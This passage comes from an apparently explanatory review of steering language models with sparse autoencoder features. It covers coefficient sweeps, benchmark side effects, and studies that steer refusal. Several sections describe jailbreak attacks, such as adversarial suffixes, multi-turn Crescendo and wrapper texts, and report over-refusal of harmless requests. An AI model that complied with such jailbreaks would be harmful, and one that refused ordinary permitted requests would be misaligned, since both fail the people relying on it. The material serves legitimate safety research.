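| Metaphysical questions | Philosophical words | 2.8% | 18.1% | 48.6% | 51.4% | 1.4% |
| | Flagged answers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.2% | 88.9% |

Pushing the art feature harder produces more philosophical words, apart from a small dip at the top of the range. The metaphysics feature's curve rises and then collapses, much like the disclaimer feature's, but at +1000 nearly nine in ten answers were word loops or a jumble of tokens, so philosophical words disappeared along with almost all others. The researchers call this pattern "breakdown" and reserve "mode switch" for a curve that turns while the text stays coherent.

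A graph of the behaviour alone doesn't distinguish a switch from a breakdown, because the curve rises and then falls in both cases. A sweep with too few coefficients can also make either look like a monotonic response. If the researchers had stopped at +500, the metaphysics feature would have looked harmless and slightly effective.

The sweeps also show the sudden onset that the odds calculation predicts. In Llama, a feature for encyclopedic talk about AI capabilities had no measurable effect on the practical prompts up to a coefficient of +5. At +10, its vocabulary appeared in 80% of the recipes, 60% of the engine explanations and 50% of the tyre instructions. Word diversity was slightly above the unsteered level, and 83% of the answers were intact. This is the study's clearest example of a push that inserts unrelated content into fluent text. A philosophy feature in Qwen had a similarly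 sudden onset. Philosophical words appeared in none of the practical answers at +500 and in 53% to 73% of them at +1000, but by then word diversity had fallen to 0.39.

### Pushing three features at once

Sweeping one feature at a time can miss functions that several features share. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added together the directions of three Qwen features (for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder) and applied the sum at a coefficient of −500. Suppressing the philosophy feature alone by that amount had left the practical answers usable. With all three suppressed, the model kept the outline of a recipe but filled it with invented codes. One recipe began "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and listed its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+". The engine explanation got stuck on "high-pressure, and high-pressure".

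The researchers conclude that the features can substitute for one another, so a model loses the ability to fill a text with sensible content only when all three are removed. But the three directions together push almost twice as hard as one, so the joint condition is more fairly compared with a single feature at −1000. A detector for placeholder codes flagged 7 of 72 answers (9.7%) in the joint condition and 1 of 90 (1.1%) with the philosophy feature alone at that coefficient. The joint rate is about nine times as high, but the confidence intervals just overlap.

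The size of the push accounts for even more of the difference in the positive direction. At +500, the three features together put philosophical words into 32 of 36 practical answers, while the philosophy feature alone put them into none of 45. When the researchers doubled the single feature's coefficient to match the size of the combined push, it put them into 25 of 45. The rate for the three features together was then 1.6 times the rate for the single feature.

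They also tested whether suppressing any three features would have the same effect. They chose five other sets of three features that were active in practical answers, unrelated to the introspective vocabulary, and matched in combined length. Suppressing these sets never produced placeholder codes in 360 answers, but it did damage the answers in other ways. The repetition rule flagged between 8.3% and 54.2% of the answers, depending on the set, compared with 4.2% for the original three.

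So the original three features differ from the others in the kind of damage they cause, and by the repetition rule they cause less damage. The difference in kind depends on a detector that looks for codes in capital letters and for "Vc." followed by a number, both forms that the joint condition had produced. The detector would miss another set of features that emptied a recipe of content in a different way.

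### Random directions of the same size

The last row of the grid tests whether the damage from steering depends on the direction of the push or only on its size. For Qwen, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen drew 50 random directions, pushed along each at −1000 and generated 2,400 answers. These pushes lengthened and turned the stream almost exactly as much as the philosophy feature did at −1000 and the three features did at −500. The two researchers also ran smaller versions on Gemma and Llama with five random directions. The Qwen rows below cover all six prompts, and the Gemma and Llama rows cover only the practical ones.

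| Model | What the researchers pushed | Coefficient | Flagged answers | Relative word diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | One feature | −1000 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| Qwen | Three features | −500 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Qwen | Random directions | −1000 | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Gemma | Three features | +200 | 58.3% | 0.40 |
| Gemma | Random directions | +345 | 1.7% | not reported |
| Llama | One feature | −17.9 | 12.5% | 0.27 |
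| Llama | Three features | −10 | 20.8% | 0.30 |
| Llama | Random directions | −17.9 | 0% | 0.90 |
| Llama | One feature | +17.9 | 0% | 0.79 |
| Llama | Three features | +10 | 0% | 0.42 |
| Llama | Random directions | +17.9 | 2.5% | 0.94 |

In Gemma and Llama, pushes along feature directions could do far more damage than pushes of the same size along random ones. This makes sense if later layers respond strongly to directions the model uses and weakly to random ones. In Gemma, however, the difference appeared only for positive pushes. At −200, the three features damaged 2.8% of practical answers and matching random directions damaged 5.0%, which is no real difference.

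The Qwen figures do not fit the researchers' general claim that features damage unrelated tasks and random directions do not. In Qwen, random pushes triggered the repetition rule about twice as often as feature pushes and reduced word diversity as much as the single feature did. Only the placeholder detector flagged feature answers more often, at 7 in 72 compared with 6 in 2,400 random answers. Random pushes of this size were clearly harmful, though the kind of damage differed, since most random answers to the recipe prompt were still recognisable recipes.

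The same comparison casts doubt on whether joint steering is special in Llama. One feature pushed to −17.9 did about as much damage as three pushed to −10. In Gemma, a single feature at +400, a somewhat larger push than the joint one, spoiled 38.9% of practical answers. Much of the harm seems to come from pushing hard enough along a direction the model uses, whether that direction comes from one feature or three.

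### Damage that the usual checks miss

The standard rule for repetition and length can miss damage caused by steering. In the disclaimer sweep at +500, it flagged none of the 96 answers, although their word diversity had fallen to less than half of the unsteered level. With three features at +500, it also flagged 0% of the answers to the practical prompts, where diversity was 0.35 and no answer was intact. Steered models often repeat whole phrases, which the rule misses, or keep writing grammatical sentences with a shrinking vocabulary.

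Word diversity cannot fully replace the rule because it can miss problems that the rule detects. With three features at −1000, diversity was 0.95 of normal, but the rule flagged 30.6% of answers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore recommend checking both. They chose the thresholds for counting an answer as intact by inspection and have not calibrated them against human ratings.

A likelihood check can let loops through, because earlier repetitions in the context make the next one easy for the unsteered model to predict. It also tends to penalise genuine changes of style. At a high coefficient, one Qwen feature produced strings such as ", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings". Their negative log-probability per token was only 1.3 times that of normal text, so they passed a limit of 2. The disclaimer feature at +500 scored 6.8 times the normal value and failed, although some of its answers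 were fluent text in an unexpected voice.

These weaknesses matter for any claim about how common mode switches are. The researchers swept the coefficient for the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features, generating 12,000 answers. Using a rule they had fixed beforehand, they classified 38 features as monotonic or flat, 11 as breakdown and one as a switch. That one was the feature that wrote the comma-separated strings, and inspection showed that it was not a real switch.

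The rule could not have found the disclaimer feature either, because it required the words typical of a feature's unsteered answers to become less frequent, and for this feature they became more frequent. A second search looked for any large change in vocabulary and sent the ten most changed cases to blind review. The reviewers, who were told to reject by default, judged all ten degenerate. The ten included the art feature, the study's example of a coherent monotonic response. Judging by its score, the disclaimer feature at +500 should also have been one of the ten.

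This does not show that switches are rare. In Qwen, the positive pushes strong enough to change the model's voice also damaged its text, which left almost no range of coefficients where a switch could appear in coherent text. Gemma and Llama kept their word diversity at the coefficients where their effects appeared, but the researchers have not run the 50-feature search on them. The evidence for switches is therefore one clean case, on three prompts, in a model of about two billion parameters. The labels also came from the study's own small pools of answers. A label drawn from a broad range of text might have described both voices from the start.

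### Trading fluency for the target behaviour

Plotting the intended effect against text quality makes a sweep more useful for choosing a coefficient. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, did this with a task in which Llama 3.1 8B writes one question about a debate topic. The prompt does not specify the kind of question, and steering has to produce one of seven kinds, such as questions about causes, consequences, evidence or alternatives. A judge model classifies each question and scores its fluency and form from 0 to 5, across 200 topics.

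Morise steered with combinations of features. An algorithm chose the amount of each feature to make the pattern of active features resemble the pattern in example questions of the target kind. For five of the seven kinds, raising the coefficient at first produced more questions of the right kind while the quality score stayed high, but beyond some point quality fell. For questions about causes and about evidence, quality began to fall at smaller coefficients, and the initial improvement with little loss of quality was less clear.

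When Morise steered Llama towards asking about causes, at most around 70% of its questions did so. The best result fell to 44% when he required an average quality score of at least 4.5. He suggests that Llama seldom asks such questions unprompted, so steering has to move it further from its normal behaviour. If so, that explanation applies to Llama rather than to questions about causes in general, because steering Gemma-2-9B produced them at least 95% of the time, with quality scores above 4.9.

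The quality score depends on brevity as well as fluency. A perfect score requires a single short question with no preface, and a fluent question followed by a long explanation earns only 2. Part of the decline may therefore come from extra text, which would matter less to many users than broken grammar.

To see what the push does inside the model, Morise also added the vector at a single token at layer 16 and compared the active features, at that layer and four later ones, with those in the example questions of one kind. As the coefficient grew, the difference between the two patterns shrank to a minimum and then widened again, following a smooth, roughly parabolic curve. The minimum fell at similar coefficients in all five layers. So increasing the coefficient too far can move the model's internal state away from the one the researcher wanted. The internal change can also be gradual even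 when the text changes abruptly.

Little of the effect carried over to the next token. Morise concludes that maintaining the effect requires repeating the push throughout an answer, as most steering studies do.

Many studies use a sweep only to choose one coefficient for the remaining experiments. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) tried eight coefficients from 1 to 100 on MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. They chose 10 for strengthening and −10 for weakening, as a compromise between a visible change and normal-looking reports. The vectors at the steered layer have an average length of about 22. If the decoder directions have length one, a coefficient of 10 is about 45% of that average, close to the half that worked for the Eiffel Tower. Anthropic's tests gave a usable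 range of −5 to 5 in its units.

Bouzid and colleagues score changes to the intended finding separately from changes to the rest of the report. A single score would make it hard to distinguish a push that is too weak from one that changes the intended finding along with several others.

### When a model corrects steered text

The strength of the push also affects whether a model corrects an answer that has gone wrong. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary things, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them with unrelated features. Sometimes a model broke off, wrote something like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again, even though the push was still on. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began a probability answer with standing, sitting and lying positions, then restarted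 and gave a mostly sound explanation that still contained a stray reference to Snell's law of optics.

A judge model counted an answer as a correction only if it contained an explicit restart and the last attempt scored higher than the first. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 steered answers and improved in 3.8%. For each of the four smaller models, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, the rate was below 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials. Size may explain the difference, but five models from two families are too few to separate its effect from that of training.

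They set the strength separately for each feature, at the level where first attempts averaged 30 points out of 100. Individual scores were mostly either high or very low, so the average comes from a mix of good answers and derailed ones, rather than from many answers that were somewhat off-topic. This is again what we would expect if a push takes effect suddenly as it grows.

In a separate sweep of ten strengths on the 70-billion model, successful corrections peaked at 1.0% of answers, at a strength slightly below the calibrated one. Weak pushes gave the model nothing to correct, and strong ones left it unable to write a coherent correction. The sweep used the same strength for every feature, and restarts never exceeded 2.7%, compared with 7.4% when each feature had its own setting. McKenzie and colleagues explain that a uniform push produces gibberish with some features and has little effect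 with others. Any sweep that averages over features at one coefficient has the same problem.

A control experiment suggests that the large model can restart because it reads its own off-topic text, without detecting interference with its activations. The researchers took the off-topic beginnings of steered answers, gave them to the unsteered model as if it had written them, and let it continue. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. On the same prompts, the steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, and continued steering makes corrections rarer and less successful. This could also explain retractions like the one Louapre saw in his Eiffel Tower model, though restarts that led back to the original question were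 very rare in a model of that size.

The model's recovery after a restart is harder to explain. Steered continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no preceding text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matching length from the unsteered model, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic text in the context thus accounts for about half of the recovery. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, or from some internal process that counteracts the push.

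Some evidence suggests that the model's internal features contribute to the corrections. Twenty-six features responded differently to matching and mismatched pairs of questions and answers. Setting these to zero lowered the rate of successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features with similar activity did not lower it. But about half of the 26 were more active in on-topic text than in off-topic text, so "error detectors" is a poor description of the set.

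The size of the effect also depends on experimental choices, some of which favoured it. The SAE for the 70-billion-parameter model came from layer 50, but the researchers applied its directions at layer 33, partly because corrections were easier to see there. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track when going off-topic raised the rate of successful corrections from 3.8% to 14.8%. But the judge counted only explicit restarts, so a model that returned to the question without one got no credit.

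A single side-effect score for a whole answer may be the same middling value whether the model starts off-topic and then corrects itself or stays slightly off-topic throughout. A limit on answer length could also change the score by cutting off the text before the model corrects itself.

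## Benchmark tests of unrelated abilities and behaviours

Researchers measure how steering affects a model's other abilities and behaviours by giving the steered and unsteered models the same standard sets of questions and comparing their scores. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published five months after the bridge demonstration, reports such tests on Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Anthropic's test of 29 features

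The researchers took 29 features from the SAE that had supplied the bridge feature. Most concern social bias or politics, such as ageism, gender roles, racism and opposition to abortion. The full list in *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) also includes a feature for refusals and one for Asian food. They steered each feature at nine strengths between −20 and 20, a range they call arbitrary, and ran the same tests on the model at each strength.

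Two of the tests measured ability. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and PubMedQA consists of questions about the findings of medical research. A third test, BBQ, measured nine kinds of social bias. Its questions describe situations involving people from different social groups, and the test measures how often the model's answers follow a stereotype. The remaining questions, also multiple-choice, were about opinions on abortion and immigration.

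For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy was highest at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range. PubMedQA gave a similar result. Anthropic calls this range the "sweet spot" and was surprised that every feature shared it. The limits are approximate because Anthropic tested only nine strengths from −20 to 20.

The study refers readers to Templeton and colleagues for details of the method. If it also uses their unit for steering strength, the bridge demonstration at 10 and the hate-speech demonstration at 20 were both outside the coherent range, and those versions of Claude had probably lost some general ability too.

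In an example from Durmus, the model had to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it gave some endings with "he" and some with "she". With a gender-bias feature at 5, which is within the range, it gave one ending with "she" and added that nursing has historically been a female profession. At 12, which is beyond the range, it wrote about the shortage of men in primary-school teaching instead of completing the sentence. The answer at 5 is fluent and relevant, so a test of ability would probably not detect the change.

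### Side effects inside the coherent range

The team then measured bias and opinions only at coefficients between −5 and 5, where the model had kept most of its ability. Raising the gender-bias feature's coefficient from −5 to 5 increased the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%, although the feature does not necessarily fire on text about age.

The increase in gender bias may also be surprising, because the feature is labelled "gender bias awareness". Anthropic suggests that the steered model overemphasised gender and that the test counted this as bias. The label may also be inaccurate. It was based on text that activates the feature, so it could identify the topic without indicating whether steering would make the model more or less biased.

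The opinion questions also gave both expected and unexpected results. With coefficients between −5 and 5, a feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and a feature for left-wing politics lowered it by 47%. But the anti-abortion feature also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs from native workers changed that share by only 3.9%. These figures appear to be percentage points, because the study describes a fall from 25% to nearly zero as a decrease of 25%.

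The immigration feature may have had a weak effect because it represents one particular complaint about jobs, while the questions cover immigration more broadly. The anti-abortion feature may have had a strong effect because political opinions go together in the model's training text. Prompts had similar side effects. When the researchers told the model that it generally opposed abortion, it chose anti-immigration answers 51.5% of the time, compared with 16.3% when they told it that it generally supported abortion rights. However, a prompt for strong support gave 40.9%, so the pattern was not entirely regular.

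Alternatively, steering may have made the model less certain of its answers. Given two options, a less certain model moves towards choosing each 50% of the time, which would look like a shift to the right if it had chosen the right-wing option much less often before. Steering with a political-neutrality feature raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which the researchers interpreted as neutrality. It also raised anti-immigration answers by 24 points. The study reports no test with random directions, which would have shown how much of the shift any steering of that size would produce.

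Increasing either the "neutrality and impartiality" feature or the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature tended to lower bias scores on all nine BBQ categories. For the second feature, raising the coefficient from 0 to 5 lowered the age-bias score by 17%, the disability score by 7% and the overall score by about 3%. Accuracy on BBQ stayed level for this feature and fell slightly for the neutrality feature. Many BBQ questions deliberately give too little information, so the right answer is that one cannot tell. A model that chose this answer more often would look less biased but would also get some questions wrong where the text does give the answer, which may explain the small loss of accuracy.

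Anthropic lists several limitations of these results. The team estimated accuracy from only 10 samples per question, which made the curves noisy. This noise could matter for a change of 3.9 points, though it hardly matters for one of 50. The team applied steering to the question as well as the answer, so a changed choice may result from a change in how the model interpreted the question. The study tested only 29 hand-picked features out of millions, on five sets of questions, so it can show that side effects occur within the coherent range but not how often.

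### Refusal features in Phi-3 Mini

A month later, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues at EleutherAI and Microsoft (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to use steering to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse dangerous requests more often. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer. When they asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail, it refused, and 52 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal.

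The team clamped each of these features in turn to 12 and measured refusals on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests. Feature 22373 raised refusals of unsafe requests the most, so they used it in the main experiments, clamped to 10 and 12. These are raw activation values, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's factors.

| Measure | No steering | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
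|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Successful attacks over several turns (Crescendo) | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Safe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe requests refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy (common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

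Steering made the model refuse more unsafe requests, but also many harmless ones. XSTest includes safe questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. On Wild Guard, raising the coefficient from 10 to 12 increased the rate of correct refusals by about 5 percentage points and the rate of mistaken refusals by 28.

The loss of ability is harder to explain. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in any of the benchmark answers, so the model did not lose marks by declining to answer. Accuracy fell in every main category of MMLU, including harmless subjects such as mathematics. In one GSM8K question, a building has 15 floors with 8 flats each, and three quarters of the flats are occupied. The steered model answered that 270 flats were empty, although the building has only 120.

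The side effects depended on the feature. Clamping a second refusal feature, 20528, at the same value of 12 raised correct refusals on Wild Guard to 79.1% and mistaken ones to only 19.5%. GSM8K accuracy fell by about 6 points, compared with 47 for the first feature. Clamping both features at 12 produced the most refusals and the worst side effects. MMLU accuracy was 26.0%, about the same as guessing among four options, and GSM8K accuracy was 8.3%.

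Clamping the same two features at a much lower value, 4, was enough against one kind of attack, in which an algorithm adds a string of characters that makes the model start its answer with "Sure". The attack's success rate fell from 53.8% to 13.0%, while MMLU accuracy fell by 3 points and GSM8K accuracy rose by 2 points. Clamping only feature 22373 at 4 had almost no effect on an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, and a value of 12 was needed to reduce that attack's success rate to 10%.

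The same method gave a similar trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows one of the two features the team tested there.

| Clamp value | Unsafe requests refused (Wild Guard) | Safe requests refused (Wild Guard) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 1.0 | 67.5% | 5.4% | 66.8% | 83.9% |
| 2.0 | 76.5% | 8.5% | 63.4% | 76.6% |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
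| 3.0 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |
| 4.0 | 84.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% | 0.4% |

Between 2.5 and 3.0, MMLU accuracy fell by 6 points, while GSM8K accuracy fell from 60.7% to 7.1%. On GSM8K the model has to write out several steps of reasoning, and one bad step can make the answer wrong, whereas on MMLU it only has to give a letter. The width of the coherent range therefore depends on the test. Anthropic based its range of −5 to 5 on two multiple-choice tests, and a test of written reasoning might have given a narrower range.

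### A better balance in a later study

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, February 2026) had the same general aim but reached a more favourable conclusion. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse, often by wrapping the request in a story or false instructions. The researchers tested 13 kinds of jailbreak on four models and found that steering with SAE features balanced safety and usefulness better than comparable steering without an SAE.

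They chose their features differently. O'Brien and colleagues had looked for features that are active while a model refuses. Assogba and colleagues compared the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it, and averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of the request itself. The shift for feature f, averaged over all pairs of prompts, is

Δ_f = average activation in the plain request − average activation in the same words inside the jailbreak

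The team kept a feature only if its shifts were consistently in one direction under a statistical test corrected for the tens of thousands of features involved. They also discarded features that changed in more than 95% of pairs, since these probably responded to the format of the jailbreaks. They ranked the rest by the size of the typical shift relative to how much the shifts varied.

They then steered with many features at once, often tens or hundreds, each in proportion to its own shift:

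h' = h + α Σ_f Δ_f d_f

The sum covers the selected features, and α sets the overall strength. In Llama, the jailbreaks had suppressed all 25 of the highest-ranked features, so steering mostly restored activity that the jailbreaks had removed. The team also steered at middle layers instead of the sixth layer and used public SAEs with 65,000 to 131,000 features.

Finally, they chose the number of features and the strength that gave the safest results without lowering any of three measures of usefulness by more than a given limit. The measures were MMLU, IFEval (a test of following precise instructions) and a judge's rating of fluency. All scores in the table are out of 100.

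| Model | Setting | Safety | MMLU | IFEval | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No steering | 67.5 | 68.2 | 84.5 | 99.8 |
| | No loss above 10 points | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.7 | 95.9 |
| | No limit on losses | 99.3 | 64.4 | 29.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No steering | 53.3 | 74.3 | 80.2 | 99.8 |
| | No loss above 10 points | 70.4 | 73.7 | 72.8 | 92.0 |
| | No limit on losses | 99.2 | 73.4 | 30.0 | 6.1 |

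With the 10-point limit, MMLU accuracy hardly changed in these two models and fell by 1.0 and 2.6 points in the two Gemma models. The main side effect was that all four models became worse at following instructions as their safety improved. The researchers see a close link between safety and instruction following, which makes sense because many jailbreaks consist largely of instructions. On a separate test of harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake, performance declined more slowly than on IFEval.

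It is hard to say how much better this is than the Phi-3 method, because Assogba and colleagues did not run that method on their tests. The only model used in both studies is Llama 3.1 8B. On that model, O'Brien and colleagues' weak clamp of 1.0 raised refusals of unsafe requests by 7.7 points and lowered the MMLU score by 1.1 points. The new method, with the 10-point limit, raised its safety score by 6.6 points and lowered the MMLU score by 0.8 points. The comparison is rough because the safety scores measure different things, but it suggests that gentle steering lowered MMLU scores only slightly with either method.

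The methods differ more when steering is strong. The older method's MMLU score fell to 40.0% at a clamp of 4, while the new method's was still 64.4% at its strongest setting. The researchers also tested their selection procedure by removing parts of it. Removing either the comparison of matching words or the statistical filter made steering work worse, and removing both produced a very safe but nearly useless model. This is good evidence that the choice of features mattered, and it fits with the large difference in side effects between the two refusal features in Phi-3.

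### What an MMLU score misses

At the strongest steering setting, Llama's answers to harmful requests got the judge's lowest possible fluency rating, but the model still scored 64.4% on MMLU, less than 4 points below its unsteered score. Its safety score was nearly perfect, probably in part because unreadable answers don't help anyone commit a crime. Someone who looked only at the safety and MMLU scores would conclude that steering had worked with almost no side effects.

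Even a wider set of ability tests covers only one kind of side effect. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, use the term specificity for the extent to which steering changes only its target, and divide it into three kinds:

- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that behaviour closely related to the target stays as it should.
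- Robustness means that this related behaviour also survives unusual or adversarial prompts.

Their main example is the reverse of the Phi-3 experiment. They steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They wanted to preserve a related behaviour, refusing harmful requests. To test robustness, they put each of 25 jailbreak texts in front of each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 2,500 prompts.

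Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods but left out SAEs, because earlier comparisons had found them weaker and sometimes damaging. The five methods obtain a direction from labelled examples or by training a vector directly. The table gives results for three of them on Llama 3.1 8B. The safety columns show how rarely the answers were harmful, with 100 as the best score.

| Method | Borderline harmless requests answered | MMLU | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety with a jailbreak added |
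|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 84% | 55% | 97 | 55 |
| Difference between average activations | 92% | 48% | 93 | 27 |
| Weights of a trained classifier | 94% | 55% | 87 | 25 |
| Refusal of harmless requests removed, other refusals protected | 93% | 54% | 94 | 30 |

The last method passes the usual checks. It makes the model more helpful, lowers its MMLU score by one point and preserves most refusals of plain harmful requests. But it lowers safety under jailbreaks from 55 to 30. The first two methods also used examples in which the model correctly refused, yet this explicit protection of refusals did not prevent the loss. Across the four models and five methods, safety under jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 points.

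Goyal and Daumé compared the activations for different kinds of request and found that those for harmful requests with a jailbreak are close to those for harmless requests, since a jailbreak is meant to disguise the request. They suggest this is why steering a model to answer more harmless requests also makes it more likely to answer disguised harmful ones. They report the same failure of robustness when they steered models to stop giving answers that their source text does not support.

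These studies leave open whether SAE features would do better. The explanation does not depend on how the direction is found, and steering with a fixed set of SAE features also amounts to adding a fixed vector. But choosing features more selectively might yield a direction along which disguised and harmless requests differ.

The SAE studies each covered only some of the three kinds of specificity. Anthropic tested general abilities and related opinions, but not whether its results held under adversarial prompts. O'Brien and colleagues tested general abilities, and their counts of mistaken refusals are a test of control. Assogba and colleagues did the same and also tried jailbreaks that they had not used to choose the features. These jailbreaks tested whether the intended effect carried over to new attacks, not whether harmless behaviour survived them.

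### The size of a loss and its cause

Benchmarks are good at measuring how much steering reduces a model's abilities, but they are little help in finding out why. Phi-3's score on MMLU could have fallen from 68.8% to 36.0% because steering blocked access to its stored knowledge, made it misinterpret the questions, or stopped it from giving correct answers it had worked out.

O'Brien and colleagues report one clue. The steered model chose option C far more often than any other, although the correct answers were spread about evenly over the four letters. Suppose the model answered a share p of the questions as well as before and chose C for all the others, which would be right a quarter of the time. Its accuracy would be

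0.688p + 0.25(1 − p)

This equals 0.36 when p is about 0.25. So a model that had lost no knowledge but chose C automatically on three quarters of the questions would get the same score as one that had lost much of its knowledge. Reordering the answers would help to distinguish these cases. But the preference for C cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell on GSM8K, which has no lettered answers.

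Without steering, the model running on the SAE's approximation scored 66.5% on MMLU and 85.7% on GSM8K, so approximation errors could explain very little of the damage. To check whether the problem was specific to refusal features, the team also steered a feature for Western philosophy. This sometimes lowered benchmark scores more than steering refusal features did, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

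The philosophy feature also affected refusals. In the 250-prompt sample, clamping the feature at 12 raised the refusal rate for safe requests from 5.8% to 30% and lowered it for unsafe requests from 57.5% to 34%. The judge model may have counted some evasive digressions as refusals. For example, when asked how to cancel a mobile subscription, the steered model discussed Kant's idea of the self.

In another experiment, the researchers multiplied feature 22373 by large factors instead of clamping it. MMLU accuracy dropped sharply once the factor exceeded 500. Multiplying zero has no effect, so the feature must be at least slightly active on ordinary exam questions. The model may use this direction for something besides refusal, or the feature may only overlap with others that matter for the exam.

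The loss may have occurred because other abilities depend on the chosen direction, or because the push was too large for that layer, and these results don't show which. Repeating the benchmarks while pushing the model equally hard in random directions would help to distinguish the two explanations. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen made this comparison for damage to text, but O'Brien and colleagues report no such test.

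## Surveys of many features: which ones change the output, and at which layers

O'Brien and colleagues steered two features in Phi-3 Mini that were both active during a refusal, but at the same clamp value one damaged the model's performance on mathematics far more than the other. The text that activates a feature is evidently a poor guide to what steering with it will do. Surveys run the same test on many features, sometimes thousands, to find out how common this mismatch is and whether a measurement that takes little compute can identify the useful features beforehand.

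### Why a feature that detects a concept need not produce it

SAE training makes a feature's decoder direction help reconstruct the residual stream on tokens where the feature fires, but it doesn't constrain what later layers do with that direction.

A feature that fires on the word "primary" detects the word the model has just read, but the model's task is to predict the next word, and "primary" seldom follows "primary". Strengthening the feature may therefore make the model write as though it had just read "primary", for instance by continuing with "school". A researcher who wanted the word "primary" in the output would conclude that steering had failed, even though the feature detects the word well.

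In a personal project described on a forum in 2026, a developer fine-tuned a Gemma model on system prompts that gave a value for each of five personality traits, such as 0.90 for neuroticism. Several SAE features tracked the neuroticism value with correlations of around 0.9, but steering them had little or no reliable effect. The developer then ranked the SAE's features by how well they matched a steering vector that did change the model's personality. The features that tracked the neuroticism value had a median rank of 7,695, while features that distinguished anxious text from calm text had a median rank of 70. For refusal, though, 13 of the 32 features that best detected it were also among the top 32 in the steering vector.

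### The input score and the output score

Arad and colleagues express the difference between detecting and producing with two scores. Both use the feature's top 20 logit-lens tokens.

For the input score, they take 20 to 100 passages that strongly activate the feature and note the token in each where the activation peaks. The score is the share of these peak tokens that appear in the list of 20 tokens that the feature's direction would promote.

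They calculate the output score in four steps:

1. Run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and record the rank and probability of each listed token as the next token.
2. Run it again with the feature's activation raised by 10 times the largest activation of any feature on that prompt.
3. For each run, take the best-ranked token in the list, with rank r and probability p, and calculate P = (1 − r/V) · p, where V is the size of the vocabulary.
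4. Subtract the unsteered value of P from the steered one.

Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is close to 1 for any token near the top of the ranking. The output score is therefore almost the same as the probability of the most likely token on the list under strong steering. Computing the score takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics card and requires no examples of the concept.

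Two features show the extremes.

| | Layer 8, feature 9508 | Layer 22, feature 8827 |
|---|---|---|
| Top logit-lens tokens | Forms of "primary" | Forms of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.822 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.808 |
| "She saw a…" with a moderate push | A teacher "responsible for teaching her son" | A girl in the crowd, "her hair a mess" |
| With a strong push | "school" repeated | "hair" repeated |

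Arad and colleagues count the moderate push on the first feature as having no effect, since none of the listed tokens appeared. But the output mentions a teacher and her pupil, so the push may have moved the text towards a topic related to primary schools, which counting the listed tokens would not detect. One sentence is too little to tell.

The hair feature's input score of zero means only that the feature doesn't peak on words for hair, not that it fires at random. A feature that promotes a word would plausibly fire when that word is likely to come next.

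### Where in the network each kind appears

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in all. Features in early layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third of the network showed the reverse pattern, and those in the middle layers had low scores on both.

Most features scored near zero on at least one of the two measures. Steering with the few that scored high on both often produced words that commonly appear with the word the feature detects. A feature at layer 18 with "contact" as its top token had an input score of 0.867 and an output score of 0.215, and steering with it made the model write about "the lenses of the lenses". A feature for "missions" produced "statement", and one for "long" produced "term".

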